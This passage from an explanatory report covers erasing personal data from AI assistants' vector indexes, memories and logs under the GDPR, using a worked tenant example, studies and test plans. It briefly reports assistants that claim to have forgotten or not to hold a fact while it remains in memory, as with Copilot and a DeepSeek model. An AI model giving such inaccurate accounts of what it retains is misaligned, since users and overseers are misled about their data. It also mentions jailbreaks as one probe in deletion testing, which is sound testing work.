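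That defence would be weak, because the association holds Mara's own message and has no public interest in keeping it searchable. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which reports on a joint action by 32 data protection authorities, gives better support for real removal. It recommends that controllers follow established standards for destroying data, verify that erasure has taken place and be able to demonstrate it. It also notes that the Court of Justice in *Nowak* described erasing exam scripts as destroying them. The recommendations are not binding, but they make it hard to defend marking a record as deleted without setting a date for its removal. Soft deletion followed by compaction within days is much easier to justify.

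### What the authorities found in 2025

The 32 authorities contacted 7,943 organisations during 2025 and received 764 answers. Nine of the authorities ran formal investigations, and the other 23 were gathering facts. Almost two thirds rated compliance as average. The EDPB lists seven recurring problems:

1. Many controllers had no procedure for erasure requests, or an incomplete or outdated one. Seventeen authorities raised this.
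2. Staff lacked training and did not always recognise a request.
3. Controllers told people too little about the right and how to use it.
4. Some applied the legal exceptions automatically, without looking at the individual case.
5. Some did not know how long they should keep different kinds of data.
6. Many had no specific way of dealing with backups.
7. Some anonymised data instead of deleting it, and did so badly.

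Each authority chose whom to ask, many answers were voluntary, and public bodies supplied more than half of them, so the results do not measure compliance across Europe. The survey also covered erasure in general, not AI systems specifically. About 70% of the controllers received fewer than ten requests a year. An organisation with so few may never reach a threshold such as Qdrant's 20% through erasure requests alone, so it needs to schedule its own rebuilds.

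Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about backups. Many controllers left backups out of erasure by default and gave no reason. Others waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one, and the wait varied widely. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup is not always advisable, since its purpose is to restore data intact after an attack or a failure. A controller that leaves a backup unaltered should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. Some controllers replace the data in their backups with random characters, which the EDPB lists as good practice. The EDPB has not settled how long "without undue delay" allows for backups and may issue guidance on this.

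The authorities found that some controllers, when anonymising data, had only masked part of it or replaced names with codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. The equivalent in a vector index would be to remove Mara's account number and keep her embedding. Someone might still invert the embedding, or match it to her through a log or a backup. The association has no use for an anonymous vector about a back operation, so it should delete the embedding too.

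### A procedure for Mara's chunk

Suppose Mara's request arrives on 1 June and the association keeps nightly backups for 30 days.

1. Confirm that the request comes from Mara and that a legal ground applies, for example that she has withdrawn her consent or that the association no longer needs the information. Check the exceptions for this chunk in particular, and write down the reason for any refusal.
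2. Search by her account number for every chunk that contains the message, including earlier versions and copies on other servers, and note their IDs.
3. Delete the message from the chat history, or at least exclude it from indexing, so that the next run cannot create the chunk again.
4. Call the delete function for each ID on 2 June and confirm that searches no longer return the chunk.
5. Remove the data from the disk on 3 June. In Qdrant, this means making sure that the affected segments go through a rebuild. In Weaviate, check that no minimum is delaying the cleanup. In Chroma, rebuild the vector index without keeping the old one, vacuum the SQLite file and clean the write-ahead log. With the FAISS index from the test, build a new index from the remaining records.
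6. Delete the old index file, along with any temporary copies and any snapshots that nobody needs for recovery. If the chunk has its own key, destroy the key and every copy of it.
7. Inspect the new index file itself, since an empty search result looks the same after soft deletion.
8. Put the chunk's ID, without its text, on a list of deletions to repeat whenever someone restores a backup. Keep the list outside the backups. The last backup with the embedding dates from the night of 2 June and expires on 2 July.
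9. Have the index host confirm in writing that it has done the same with its own copies and backups, and when the last of them expires.
10. Reply to Mara by 1 July. Tell her that the chunk is gone from the index, that one backup will hold it until the following day, and that the association will delete it again if it has to restore that backup.

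## Deleting what the model wrote from a record

By 3 June, the association has deleted Mara's message from the chat history and the message's chunk from the index. If she asks about vacancies the next day, the assistant may still leave out the upper floors. The extracted fact, the weekly summary and the profile entry are separate records with their own IDs, and a delete function removes only the record whose ID it receives.

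Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often such copies survive. They planted random codes in past chats and had a model extract the key facts. After deleting the codes from the original chats, they could still recover about 20% of them from the extracted facts, the same share as when they had deleted nothing. Rewriting the extracted facts from the cleaned chats, or removing the codes from them directly, reduced the share to zero. The deletion test used only 50 chat histories. Ordinary facts probably survive more often than these codes, because a model is more likely to keep "back operation" in a summary than a code like XQ7-VIOLET-3829.

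Existing memory software does little about this. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems, including mem0 and Zep. After they deleted, corrected or invalidated a source, the systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available to the agent.

### Lineage and its closure

To find the copies, the software has to record which stored items the model was working from each time it wrote something. This record is the new item's lineage, and the items it was written from are its parents. An item's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. For a set Φ of items to delete, Ameur and colleagues define the lineage closure as

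Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

where Anc(o) is the set of o's ancestors. The closure therefore contains the items in Φ and everything that has at least one of them as an ancestor. Suppose Mara reported her leaking tap shortly after mentioning her operation, while the earlier message was still in the prompt. The closure of the earlier message then contains the message itself and these items:

| Item | Parents | Does it reveal the operation? |
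|---|---|---|
| Chunk with its embedding | The message | Yes |
| Extracted fact, "Mara needs a ground-floor flat" | The message | It hints at it |
| Repair note, "Kitchen tap leaks" | The message and her report about the tap | No |
| Weekly summary | All her messages that week | Yes |
| Profile entry | The weekly summary and others | It hints at it |
| Cached answer | Her later question about flats and the extracted fact | Yes, in the stored question |
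| Log line | The same question and fact | Yes |

The nightly backup has no lineage of its own but contains copies of all eight items.

Deleting Mara's first message does not affect her later question, which also mentions her back operation. She wrote the question herself, so it has no parents and is not in the closure. The association has to start the deletion from both messages, and it needs a search or Mara's help to find the second.

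The software has to record lineage as it writes, because the lineage may be impossible to reconstruct later. Ding and colleagues warn that summaries that drop detail may already have destroyed the trail a deletion would follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every memory entry include a timestamp and record whether it came from the user, a document or the model's inference.

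### Facts that return after deletion

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) demonstrated the problem in three commercial assistants in August 2026. A user told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget that fact, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Microsoft 365 Copilot removed a sensitive fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain the information, but used it again because it was still in the chat history.

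The Gemini user mentioned living in Paris and later deleted every message that named the city, but a reply from Gemini about swimming in the Seine remained. When the user asked for a job application that named a preferred city, Gemini named Paris. These are single demonstrations, so they cannot show how often such failures happen. But the Gemini case shows that searching for the deleted word is not enough, because a remaining reply can imply it.

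Ohrimenko's remedy is DeLLM, a system that sits between the user and the model. Under its definition, a message taints a reply if it was in the prompt for that reply, or if it tainted something else in the prompt. Deleting a message means deleting everything it taints, which is the same set as the message's lineage closure. DeLLM stores these connections in a provenance graph, with an arrow from each message in a prompt to the reply. When a user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the arrows and removes everything it reaches.

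Most chatbots include the latest messages in every prompt, so each reply influences the next, and deleting one message would require deleting the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model only the five stored messages most similar to the new one, or fewer if the similarity is low.

In one test, 100 invented people each shared ten facts and later asked the system to delete one of them. With DeLLM, the share of correct answers about the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%. A model that kept the full chat, with an instruction to remove facts on request, still answered at least 96% of those questions correctly. A model that had never received the facts scored 1% to 2% by guessing. Answers about the other facts remained almost all correct.

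The short prompts had mixed effects on usefulness. On 100 conversations between people, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with one model and 69% with another, compared with 84% and 76% when the models read the whole conversation. On a larger collection of facts about invented authors, it outperformed the full history by 21 and 2 percentage points.

Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message that resembled the request. Removing as much as DeLLM did required a threshold so loose that accuracy on the facts people wanted to keep fell from 100% to about 26%.

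The tests assume that the user identifies the message to delete, whereas Mara would probably describe it in her own words. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the system is about to remove and asking them to confirm, which would also let Mara keep the repair note. DeLLM's definition only requires that the model can no longer receive the deleted messages, so an operator could satisfy it with soft deletion, which leaves the text on disk.

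### Keys that follow the lineage

Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues propose, is meant to protect deleted memories even from someone who later steals every file. It works as follows:

1. When the model writes a memory, the software records everything in the prompt as its parents, including recent messages and every memory the search returned. It does not try to judge which of them the model used.
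2. Each original message has a random tag t. The software computes the message's key from this tag and a master key S, as k = F(S, t).
3. A derived memory's key depends on the keys of all its parents p₁ to pₘ and on its own tag: k = HKDF(k₁ ‖ … ‖ kₘ ‖ F(S, t)). HKDF is a standard function for making keys from secret inputs, and ‖ means joining them together.
4. The software encrypts each text with its key. It encrypts embeddings in small groups, and a group's key depends on the keys of all its members.
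5. To forget a message, the software changes S so that it can no longer produce that message's key.

After the last step, nobody can compute the key for Mara's extracted fact, because one of its inputs is missing. The weekly summary and the profile entry written from it become unreadable for the same reason. The software doesn't have to locate these items, and their backup copies become unreadable too.

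Changing S in this way requires a puncturable pseudorandom function. One can picture it as a tree of random-looking numbers, where each number is enough to compute the two below it and the bottom row contains the keys. At first the software stores only the top number. To destroy one key, it computes and stores the neighbours of the path from the top to that key, then discards every number on the path. The neighbours are enough to compute every other key but not the destroyed one, because nobody can work back up the tree.

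As with any cryptographic erasure, an old copy of the master key would undo the protection, so S has to stay out of ordinary backups. Losing S would make all the memories unreadable.

Ameur and colleagues prove a result called context confinement, which explains why Linera counts the whole prompt. A model's output depends on its prompt, its weights and chance. If an item is outside the closure, neither the forgotten message nor anything written from it was in the prompt, so the item's content cannot depend on that message. The result has three limits:

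- The model's weights may already contain the information.
- Another message may repeat it, as Mara's later question does.
- Someone may have copied it out of the system before the request, for example in an email to a plumber.

### An attack on ten conversations

To test the methods, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, such as a new door code with an invented name for the building manager. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, then summarized the conversations and wrote down facts from them. The researchers deleted the 71 messages with each method and searched for the secrets as an attacker with every file and all current keys would.

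| Method | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| Logical deletion, without encryption | 70 |
| One key per record | 67 |
| One key per batch of five sessions | 67 |
| Linera, counting only the three most similar items in the prompt as parents | 13 |
| Linera, counting the whole prompt | 0 |

"Recovered" also includes cases where the attacker found a surviving item that mentioned the topic, such as a door code, or picked the right embedding out of 100. With one key per record, 60 of the 67 were exact secrets that the attacker could read in the model's own notes. Every method except Linera deleted only the original message, so an operator that also found and deleted the summaries by hand would do better than these figures.

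The models that wrote the memories in these experiments had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the main commercial assistants. The smallest copied 14 of 35 secrets word for word, and the largest copied 60 of 71. A frontier model might copy more or fewer, which would change the results for the other methods, but Linera's guarantee does not depend on what the model copies.

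mem0's own delete function creates another copy. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table. They gave mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for the sensitive topics and deleted every match. No live memory mentioned a secret afterwards, but all three were still in the files. Finding the right records is also up to the operator or its software. The mem0 connector used in *LEDGER* (2026), for instance, deletes only by ID, so a request such as "forget my back operation" removes nothing through its delete call.

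### What complete deletion costs

Linera also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the secret. Suppose a memory depends on f original turns of conversation, and users delete a random share p of all turns. Each turn survives with probability 1 − p, and the memory survives only if all f of them do:

P(survival) ≈ (1 − p)ᶠ

If users delete 1% of turns and a memory depends on 130 of them, its chance of survival is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%. If it depends on only four, the chance is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. A summary can easily depend on more than a hundred turns if the model writes it from a whole session and also reads earlier summaries.

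A single deletion request can also destroy many memories. In a run on five conversations, the model wrote about 193 memories per conversation, and deleting one turn destroyed 58 on average. When Linera was added to mem0, only one of 11 memories survived the deletion of two messages, because mem0 shows the model the last ten messages each time the model writes a memory.

The next table shows the results of deleting a random 1% of turns from the ten conversations. The answer score, out of 100, measures word overlap with the correct answer and covers only questions whose evidence survived the deletion.

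| What the model reads when it writes | Turns behind each memory | Memories lost | Score before deletion | Score after deletion | Score after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole session and earlier summaries | 181.5 | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Four turns | 3.8 | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

The formula predicted losses of 77.2% and 3.8%, which is close to the measured results.

### Losing fewer memories

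Narrowing the prompt looks like the best option in this table because it reduces the losses and improves the answers. But a model that reads only four turns never sees older memories, so it cannot correct them. If Mara reported that she had recovered, the model might add "Mara can manage stairs" and leave "Mara needs a ground-floor flat" in place. Ameur and colleagues did not measure this effect separately. Models with narrow prompts also copied secrets word for word more often, so this approach is risky without lineage.

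An operator can also rebuild lost memories from the remaining messages, which is called re-derivation. In Mara's case, the model would rewrite the weekly summary from her messages about the tap and the rent. After the 1% deletion, the researchers had to summarise 169 of 272 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one graphics card. With four-turn prompts, they had to rewrite only 57 short passages.

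Zhao and colleagues first withdraw all affected items, then put each replacement into use only after it passes a check. This order prevents the assistant from using the old summary while the model writes a new one. Even when they tried every possible repair after a deletion, they could restore only about 25% of the candidates in one set of tasks and 6% in the other, where many items needed the deleted record as input. Rebuilding also requires the original messages, so an association that deletes chats after 30 days to hold less data could not rewrite a March summary in June.

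The problem is harder within a running conversation, where each step builds on the last. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that unless the software can trace the influence of individual words, only what came before the unwanted message is certain to be unaffected by it. If the message arrived at step τ of T, the agent has to repeat T − τ + 1 steps without it, or 11 steps for a message at step 90 of 100.

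Other rules delete less because they rely on an estimate of which parents matter. In the first five conversations, Linera erased 526 items when it counted everything in the prompt as parents and 56 when it counted just the three most similar items. The narrower rule missed some summaries that contained a secret's topic, so Ameur and colleagues say an operator using it should not claim to have erased derived data.

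In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose keeping shared items that still have other valid sources. Under this rule, the sentence about Mara's back surgery would stay in her weekly summary because the summary also draws on her messages about the tap and the rent.

Guessing works better when the aim is to correct a fact. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, had a model record only the parents that supported each stored conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, this record covered about half of the full lineage, yet in tests with several chain lengths it reached 95% to 100% of the conclusions that had become wrong. Suppose tenants get priority if they are over 70 or have limited mobility, and one tenant is recorded as meeting both conditions. Correcting the mobility entry leaves the conclusion "has priority" true. Finding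 only the wrong conclusions is not enough for erasure, because a true conclusion can still reveal what the tenant wanted removed.

### Does the law require deleting the whole closure?

Article 17 of the GDPR gives Mara a right to have personal data concerning her erased. It does not mention everything a model wrote while her data was in the prompt. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *Nowak* that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. All eight of Mara's copies meet this test.

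The repair note is personal data too, but it contains nothing about her operation, so a request to erase data about the operation does not cover it. Some items in the closure may not be personal data. For example, the model might have written a general note on how the lettings policy treats medical priority while Mara's message was in the prompt. In *YS and Others* (2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in an internal document was not itself personal data, as Mondaq's *Court of Justice rules on the definition of personal data* explains. Neither case involved a language model, so a court could still decide differently about text a model wrote.

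Computer scientists have proposed stricter definitions than the law's. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) requires deletion to leave things essentially as if the person had never sent the data. In *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) describe a goal that after deletion, the database should reveal no more about a value than people could already work out from it before the value was stored. They also warn that deleting related data can itself give a clue. If all of Mara's notes about stairs and lifts disappeared on the same day, an observer could guess why. Linera leaves a similar clue, because the lineage, sizes and creation times of its items stay readable.

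The best argument for deleting the whole closure is that the association must be able to show that the erasure was complete, and a person or model checking hundreds of notes may miss a paraphrase. But this would destroy notes Mara wants to keep, such as the one about her needing extra time to reach the door. The law probably requires the association to check the closure and remove what reveals the operation, but not to delete everything in it. If the closure is too large to check reliably, deleting all of it and rebuilding is safer.

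Mara's closure is small enough to check by hand. The association should delete the extracted fact, the profile entry, the cached answer, the log line and her later question. It should rewrite the weekly summary without mentioning the operation and keep the repair note. It also has to add the IDs of the deleted items and the old summary to the list of deletions to repeat after restoring a backup. If Mara still wants to see ground-floor flats first, she can tell the assistant again without giving the reason.

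## Testing whether a deletion worked

The association has deleted or rewritten everything it found about Mara's operation, and it wants to check the result before it replies to her. The information could still be in the system even if an employee looks up the deleted IDs and gets nothing back, then asks the assistant from Mara's account whether she has had an operation and gets the answer "I don't know".

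An empty response from a database means only that one search of one store found no live record. The database gives the same response if the record was soft-deleted or if a copy remains under another ID. In a smaller run of their attack on stored files, Ameur and colleagues recovered all 35 secrets they had deleted without encryption.

The assistant's answer is even weaker evidence, because a model may withhold a fact that is in its prompt. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models whole conversations in which a user asked them to forget certain facts, and left those facts in the prompt. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, still earned credit for forgetting on 53.6% of the questions. It also often replied "I don't have that information" about facts that nobody had asked it to forget. The researchers found that a differently worded prompt usually extracts a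 fact that a system has reported as gone. In the audit of commercial assistants, for example, Copilot revealed a date of birth this way.

### What a better test needs

A tester can tell the assistant a secret code in an ordinary conversation, delete it later, and then check whether the assistant still repeats it. Chen and colleagues drew their codes from about 5.6 billion possibilities, so a model that repeats one has almost certainly read it somewhere. But real deletion requests concern facts that a model can paraphrase, and a search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase, so the tester should also plant ordinary facts, such as an invented tenant's knee operation.

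The test also needs three copies of the system that differ only in what happened to the secret:

- The **deleted** copy received the secret, and the tester then deleted it.
- The **never-told** copy received a harmless message instead.
- The **kept** copy received the secret and still has it.

If the deleted copy reveals the secret and the never-told copy does not, the deletion was incomplete. If neither the deleted copy nor the kept copy can produce the secret, the test is useless, because the question does not elicit the secret even when it has not been deleted. The audit of commercial assistants had no never-told account.

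Comparing a system with one that was never told the information applies the definition of deletion in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*. That definition covers what an operator sends to others as well as what it stores, and it is meant for honest operators who want to check their own systems. In general, an operator cannot prove deletion to a user, because it could have made a secret copy beforehand.

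The tester should ask for the secret in several ways. Xie and colleagues used indirect questions, role play, yes-or-no guesses, questions requiring several steps of reasoning, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary question can be a harder test than a jailbreak. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini refused every prompt disguised as a developer's debugging command but revealed many of the codes when asked normally.

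Testers should ask each question in a fresh session, so that the answer can only come from stored memory. They should check old sessions separately, because *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that summaries, plans and cached state in a running task can remain after the stored record is deleted. They must also inspect the files, including history tables, caches and logs, because questions alone cannot rule out a copy that the search missed.

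### Two thirds recovered with one question

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *AfterDeleteBench*, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B and two sets of 200 invented secrets. In one copy of each system, the software stored a message with the secret, copied it into a summary and deleted the original message. The other copy was never told the secret and went through the same steps with a neutral message. The researchers then asked a single question of the form "What is my ...?"

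The model gave the exact secret in 68% of cases in the first set and 64% in the second, which used new wording and new kinds of secret. Copies that had never been told the secrets produced none in 400 attempts. Further questions added little, since 3,081 of the 3,088 recoveries across all the questioning strategies came from the first question.

When the parts of a secret were in separate messages, the model recovered none of the 50 secrets in either set. This is only weak evidence that split secrets can't be recovered. In a follow-up test, the researchers stored a code's three parts separately, labelled each part and included a rule for joining them. Qwen and two other models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases, even though the complete code appeared nowhere in memory.

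With one part missing, the models never produced the complete code, but they revealed each of the other parts in at least 66% of replies. A test that counts only complete secrets would miss these partial leaks. In Mara's case, a reply that mentions a hospital stay but not her back would still be a leak.

A result of zero also has a statistical limit. If n independent tests find no leak, the 95% confidence interval for the true leak rate still extends up to

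1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The limit is 7.1% for 50 tests and 1.8% for 200. These limits apply only to secrets and questions like the ones tested.

The two-thirds figure is not an estimate for real memory software. The test's summaries copied the messages word for word, whereas a model that writes its own summaries might drop or reword the secret. The main test also put the whole memory into the prompt, so no search could miss the summary. The software had a complete record of which messages each summary came from. When it used this record to delete and rebuild the affected summaries, recovery fell to zero, as expected when no link is missing. Software with an incomplete record could do worse.

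### How an answer format can hide a leak

Saleh and colleagues nearly got a false result because their scoring software did not match their instructions to the models. The instructions told the models to put their answer in a field inside another field, but the software read only the outer level. Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium therefore scored zero in the first set of a later test, although 77 and 78 of each model's 104 replies contained the secret. Once the instructions matched the scoring, measured recovery was 72% and 75%, respectively.

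An association could easily make a similar mistake, for example by searching replies for "operation" when the assistant writes "surgery". It should keep the full replies until someone has read a sample of them, including some that the software marked as clean.

The test can also put the secret back into memory. When the researchers let Qwen store a secret it had just revealed, a later session produced it in all 76 cases, against 64 of 76 when they stored nothing. The other two models showed no consistent effect. The safest approach is to test a copy of the store with memory writing turned off, then delete the copy and the test replies.

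### Secrets that other messages reveal

Deleting a message and everything derived from it can still leave the deleted information recoverable from other messages that don't state it. Suppose Mara deletes a message about her operation but keeps the note that she needs extra time to reach the door. She has also asked for a grab rail and moved a repair visit because of a hospital appointment. None of these three messages mentions the operation, but a model that reads them all could guess that she had one.

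Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, tested this with 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversations, each covering one to three months. For every secret, they marked the messages that state it, called the disclosure D, and the other messages that imply it, called the evidence. They also listed each smallest combination S of evidence messages that is enough to work the secret out. A deletion X succeeds if

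D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

A deletion has to remove the whole disclosure and at least one message from every combination. An average secret had eight evidence messages, which formed about 16 combinations. Deleting the right three messages was usually enough to break all the combinations, and no secret needed more than five.

Zhang and colleagues used two measures of what remains after deletion. **Native recovery** is the share of secrets that a model answers correctly when the system's own search supplies the memories. **Residual recovery** is the share that the same model answers correctly when it receives every surviving item linked to the disclosure or the evidence. The first measures what the assistant would reveal, and the second measures what the store still supports. The hidden-risk share compares them:

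Hidden-risk share = (Res − Nat) / Res

The model saw the same four options in two different orders and had to choose the right answer both times to pass. It could also decline to answer. It never passed without the memory or when given only the best single evidence message, so guessing explains little of its success with the memory.

The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a store that keeps every message word for word.

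| What the researchers deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery | Hidden-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| The disclosure | 59.9% | 98.2% | 39.1% |
| The disclosure and the ten messages ranked highest by a search | 22.6% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| The disclosure and ten messages chosen by the model from 20 search results | 10.3% | 44.3% | 76.7% |

In the last row, the hidden-risk share is (44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3, or 76.7%. The assistant revealed about 47 of the 456 secrets, but about 202 could still be recovered from the store. Someone who tested only the assistant would have missed more than three quarters of the secrets that remained recoverable. The true share is slightly higher, because native recovery occasionally finds a secret that residual recovery misses.

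Across five memory designs and four models, deleting the disclosure and everything derived from it still left residual recovery at 85% to 99%, so following lineage does not solve the problem. Ten further deletions chosen by the model reduced it to 39% to 76%.

The main obstacle was finding the evidence to delete. One user asked the assistant to forget that the company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Working this out required a chain of four links, each supported by two messages. The first 20 search results contained only two of these messages, from different links. The model deleted both, but the other message for each of those links remained, so the secret could still be worked out.

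On a subset of 144 secrets, deleting all 20 search results instead of ten lowered DeepSeek's residual recovery only from 52.1% to 50.7%. Letting the model choose ten from 60 results lowered it to 39.6%. A wider search therefore helps more than extra deletions. But nearly half of the ten messages deleted in the 60-result test were not evidence for the secret, so the method is still imprecise.

Zhang and colleagues designed their secrets to leave several trails, so the results do not show how often real users leave one. They also adapted ordinary memory searches to find the evidence, and a method built for deletion might do better.

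### Does the duty to erase reach inferred facts?

The two benchmarks apply different standards, so they would give different results for many of the same deletions. If the user in the finance chief example had never mentioned the firm's owner, the other messages would still have revealed her. A copy of the system that was never told the secret would therefore recover it too. Deleting the disclosure and everything derived from it would pass the paired test for that reason, but would fail if judged by residual recovery.

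The case for the stricter standard starts with the Court of Justice's ruling in C-184/20 that the rules for sensitive data, which include health data, also cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. If an assistant can easily combine Mara's remaining messages, then together they arguably reveal her operation. If she has withdrawn her consent to the use of her health data, the association may then lack a legal condition for keeping those messages together. Erasure also achieves little for Mara if the assistant can infer her operation again next week.

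However, Article 17 gives Mara a right to have personal data erased, not a right to make a fact impossible to infer. The association may still need the other messages, since each has its own purpose. *Formalizing Data Deletion* goes further, reading the GDPR as requiring operators to delete the data but not what they derived from it. That reading is too narrow for a stored memory such as "Limited mobility", which is itself personal data about Mara. It is more convincing for a conclusion that nobody has drawn or stored.

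The goal that Chakraborty and colleagues describe also supports a limited duty, because the operator only has to ensure that people can infer no more about a deleted value than if it had never been stored. Going further means deleting more unrelated data, and the result may not last, because new records can make the deleted value easier to infer.

The limited duty is probably the better reading. The association should erase any record that reveals the operation by itself or in its obvious context, and any conclusion about the operation that the system has stored. It does not have to delete every harmless message that might contribute to a guess about the operation. The Court's rulings did not concern combinations of such messages in an AI system's memory, so this remains uncertain, particularly for health data. If the assistant later infers the operation and saves it, that new entry is health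 data and needs its own legal basis.

### A test plan for Mara's request

The association cannot go back and plant a secret in Mara's earlier records, so it should test its deletion procedure on invented tenants and test this particular deletion on a copy of her account.

For the first part, it creates 100 sets of three invented tenants, one for each of the three copies described earlier, and plants codes and ordinary health facts. If none of the 100 deleted secrets leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Some of the erasure requests should arrive in everyday language through the normal channels, to check that staff recognise them. The EDPB lists testing staff with fake requests as good practice.

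For the second part, the association builds a comparison account by feeding the messages Mara is keeping into an empty store, so the model writes new memories from them. This account has never received the messages about her operation. One authorised employee asks the model the same questions in both accounts, ten times each, using fresh sessions with memory writing turned off. The association then deletes the test copies, the replies and any logs of the test.

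| Check | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Ask about the invented tenants' secrets | The assistant reveals any secret that the association had deleted. If it cannot reveal the secrets that the association kept, the test is invalid |
| Search Mara's live files for words such as "operation" and "surgery", and the index file for the deleted IDs | A deleted item, or another record that reveals the operation, is still there |
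| Ask about her health directly, indirectly and through guesses, role play and jailbreaks | Her account reveals the operation, or part of it, and the comparison account does not |
| Ask both accounts which flats are free | The assistant consistently hides upper-floor flats from Mara or ranks them lower than in the comparison account |
| Give the model all her remaining records and ask what they suggest about her health | One record reveals the operation, or the system has stored that conclusion. If only a combination of harmless records suggests it, a person decides whether any of them should go |
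| Look for the repair note and the note about reaching the door | Either note is missing |
| Restore the backup from the night of 2 June on an isolated machine before it expires, and apply the list of deletions | A deleted item is still there |
| Repeat the checks on her account after the next weekly summary and again after a month | Information about the operation has returned without Mara mentioning it again |

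## Keeping records without defeating deletion

The association could trace Mara's copies only because its software had recorded their IDs, their dates and what the model wrote them from. But one of the eight copies is the log line that contains her question and the notes the software added to it. If an operator logs every prompt in full, the log keeps a copy of whatever the operator deletes elsewhere, but without any log the operator cannot explain an answer or show that it deleted anything. A log that refers to stored text instead of repeating it avoids most of this conflict.

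### What an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor asks why the assistant listed ground-floor flats first when Mara asked about vacancies on 31 March. The auditor needs Mara's question, the items the search returned, their order, and the model and instructions that produced the answer. The log has to record each item's version as well as its ID, because staff update the vacancy list and the model may rewrite a memory without changing its ID. It also has to record each item's author and date, since a note the model inferred deserves less trust than one an employee entered.

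*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* counts a record as complete only if it can be traced back through every summary and merger to the original message. It also describes experiments where a model made different decisions when it reused cached intermediate results than when it recomputed them from the same text, so the log should show whether a cache was used. For agents that call outside programs, Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime* adds to the log the purpose and legal basis of each call, the data sent and the region it went to.

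The entry for Mara's answer could look like this:

| Field | Sample value | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | ans-7731, 31 March, 10:42 | Random ID and time |
| Tenant | 8c41…e7 | Keyed hash of her account number |
| Question | msg-2290 | Reference to the chat history |
| First result | mem-0412, version 1, similarity 0.91 | Reference to agent memory |
| Its author | Memory model, 10 March, from msg-2107 | Reference to the lineage |
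| Second result | vac-031, version 58, similarity 0.84 | Reference to the document index |
| Its author | Lettings team, 31 March | Job role |
| Search | Index build 212, lettings items only | Plain text |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Plain text |
| Instructions | Prompt template 17 | Reference to a stored file |
| Cache | None used | Plain text |
| Reply | msg-2291, 5d02…9a | Reference and keyed hash |

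Memory mem-0412 is "Mara needs a ground-floor flat", but the entry contains nothing about her health. As long as the items exist, the auditor can look them up and rebuild the prompt. Once the association has deleted mem-0412, the auditor can still see that a memory the model wrote on 10 March came first in the search, but not what it contained. Running the same prompt again might also produce a different answer, because a model's output is usually partly random.

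A keyed hash is a short value that software computes from a text and a secret key K. For the reply, the software also includes the ID:

tag = HMAC(K, ID ‖ text)

HMAC is a standard function for this. Someone with the key can use the tag to check whether a given text is the one the assistant sent, but nobody can recover the text from the tag. Including the ID gives identical replies different tags. The tenant's hash leaves out the ID so the association can find all of Mara's entries.

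A hash without a key would protect her poorly. If account numbers have six digits, a computer can hash all one million of them almost instantly and see which one matches. With a keyed hash, only someone who has the key can test guesses this way. The association has the key, so the log is still personal data for the association. The log should also leave out the question's embedding, because someone might be able to reconstruct the question from it.

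### How full-text logs multiply a memory

Engineers like to log complete prompts, including the user's question and every note the search returned, because this makes faults easier to find. If the assistant used the memory mem-0412 in 40 answers between March and June, a full-text log contains 40 copies of it, and deleting the memory removes none of them. The model provider and any monitoring service may also keep their own logs. Many logging systems only allow software to add lines, so to remove a copy, an operator has to rewrite the whole file or wait for it to expire.

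A record of a deletion can preserve the information that was deleted. Anyone who opens a log and reads "Deleted: Mara's back operation" learns what Mara wanted removed. mem0's history table keeps the full text of deleted memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* holds that lineage records don't need the deleted text and that audit data remain subject to the operator's erasure rules.

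### What the law requires operators to record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

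Under the agreed postponement, these duties start on 2 December 2027. They would apply to the association only if its assistant counted as high-risk, for instance because it ranked applicants for social housing. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. A log of references can therefore probably satisfy Article 12 for a housing assistant, provided the referenced items are kept long enough to be useful.

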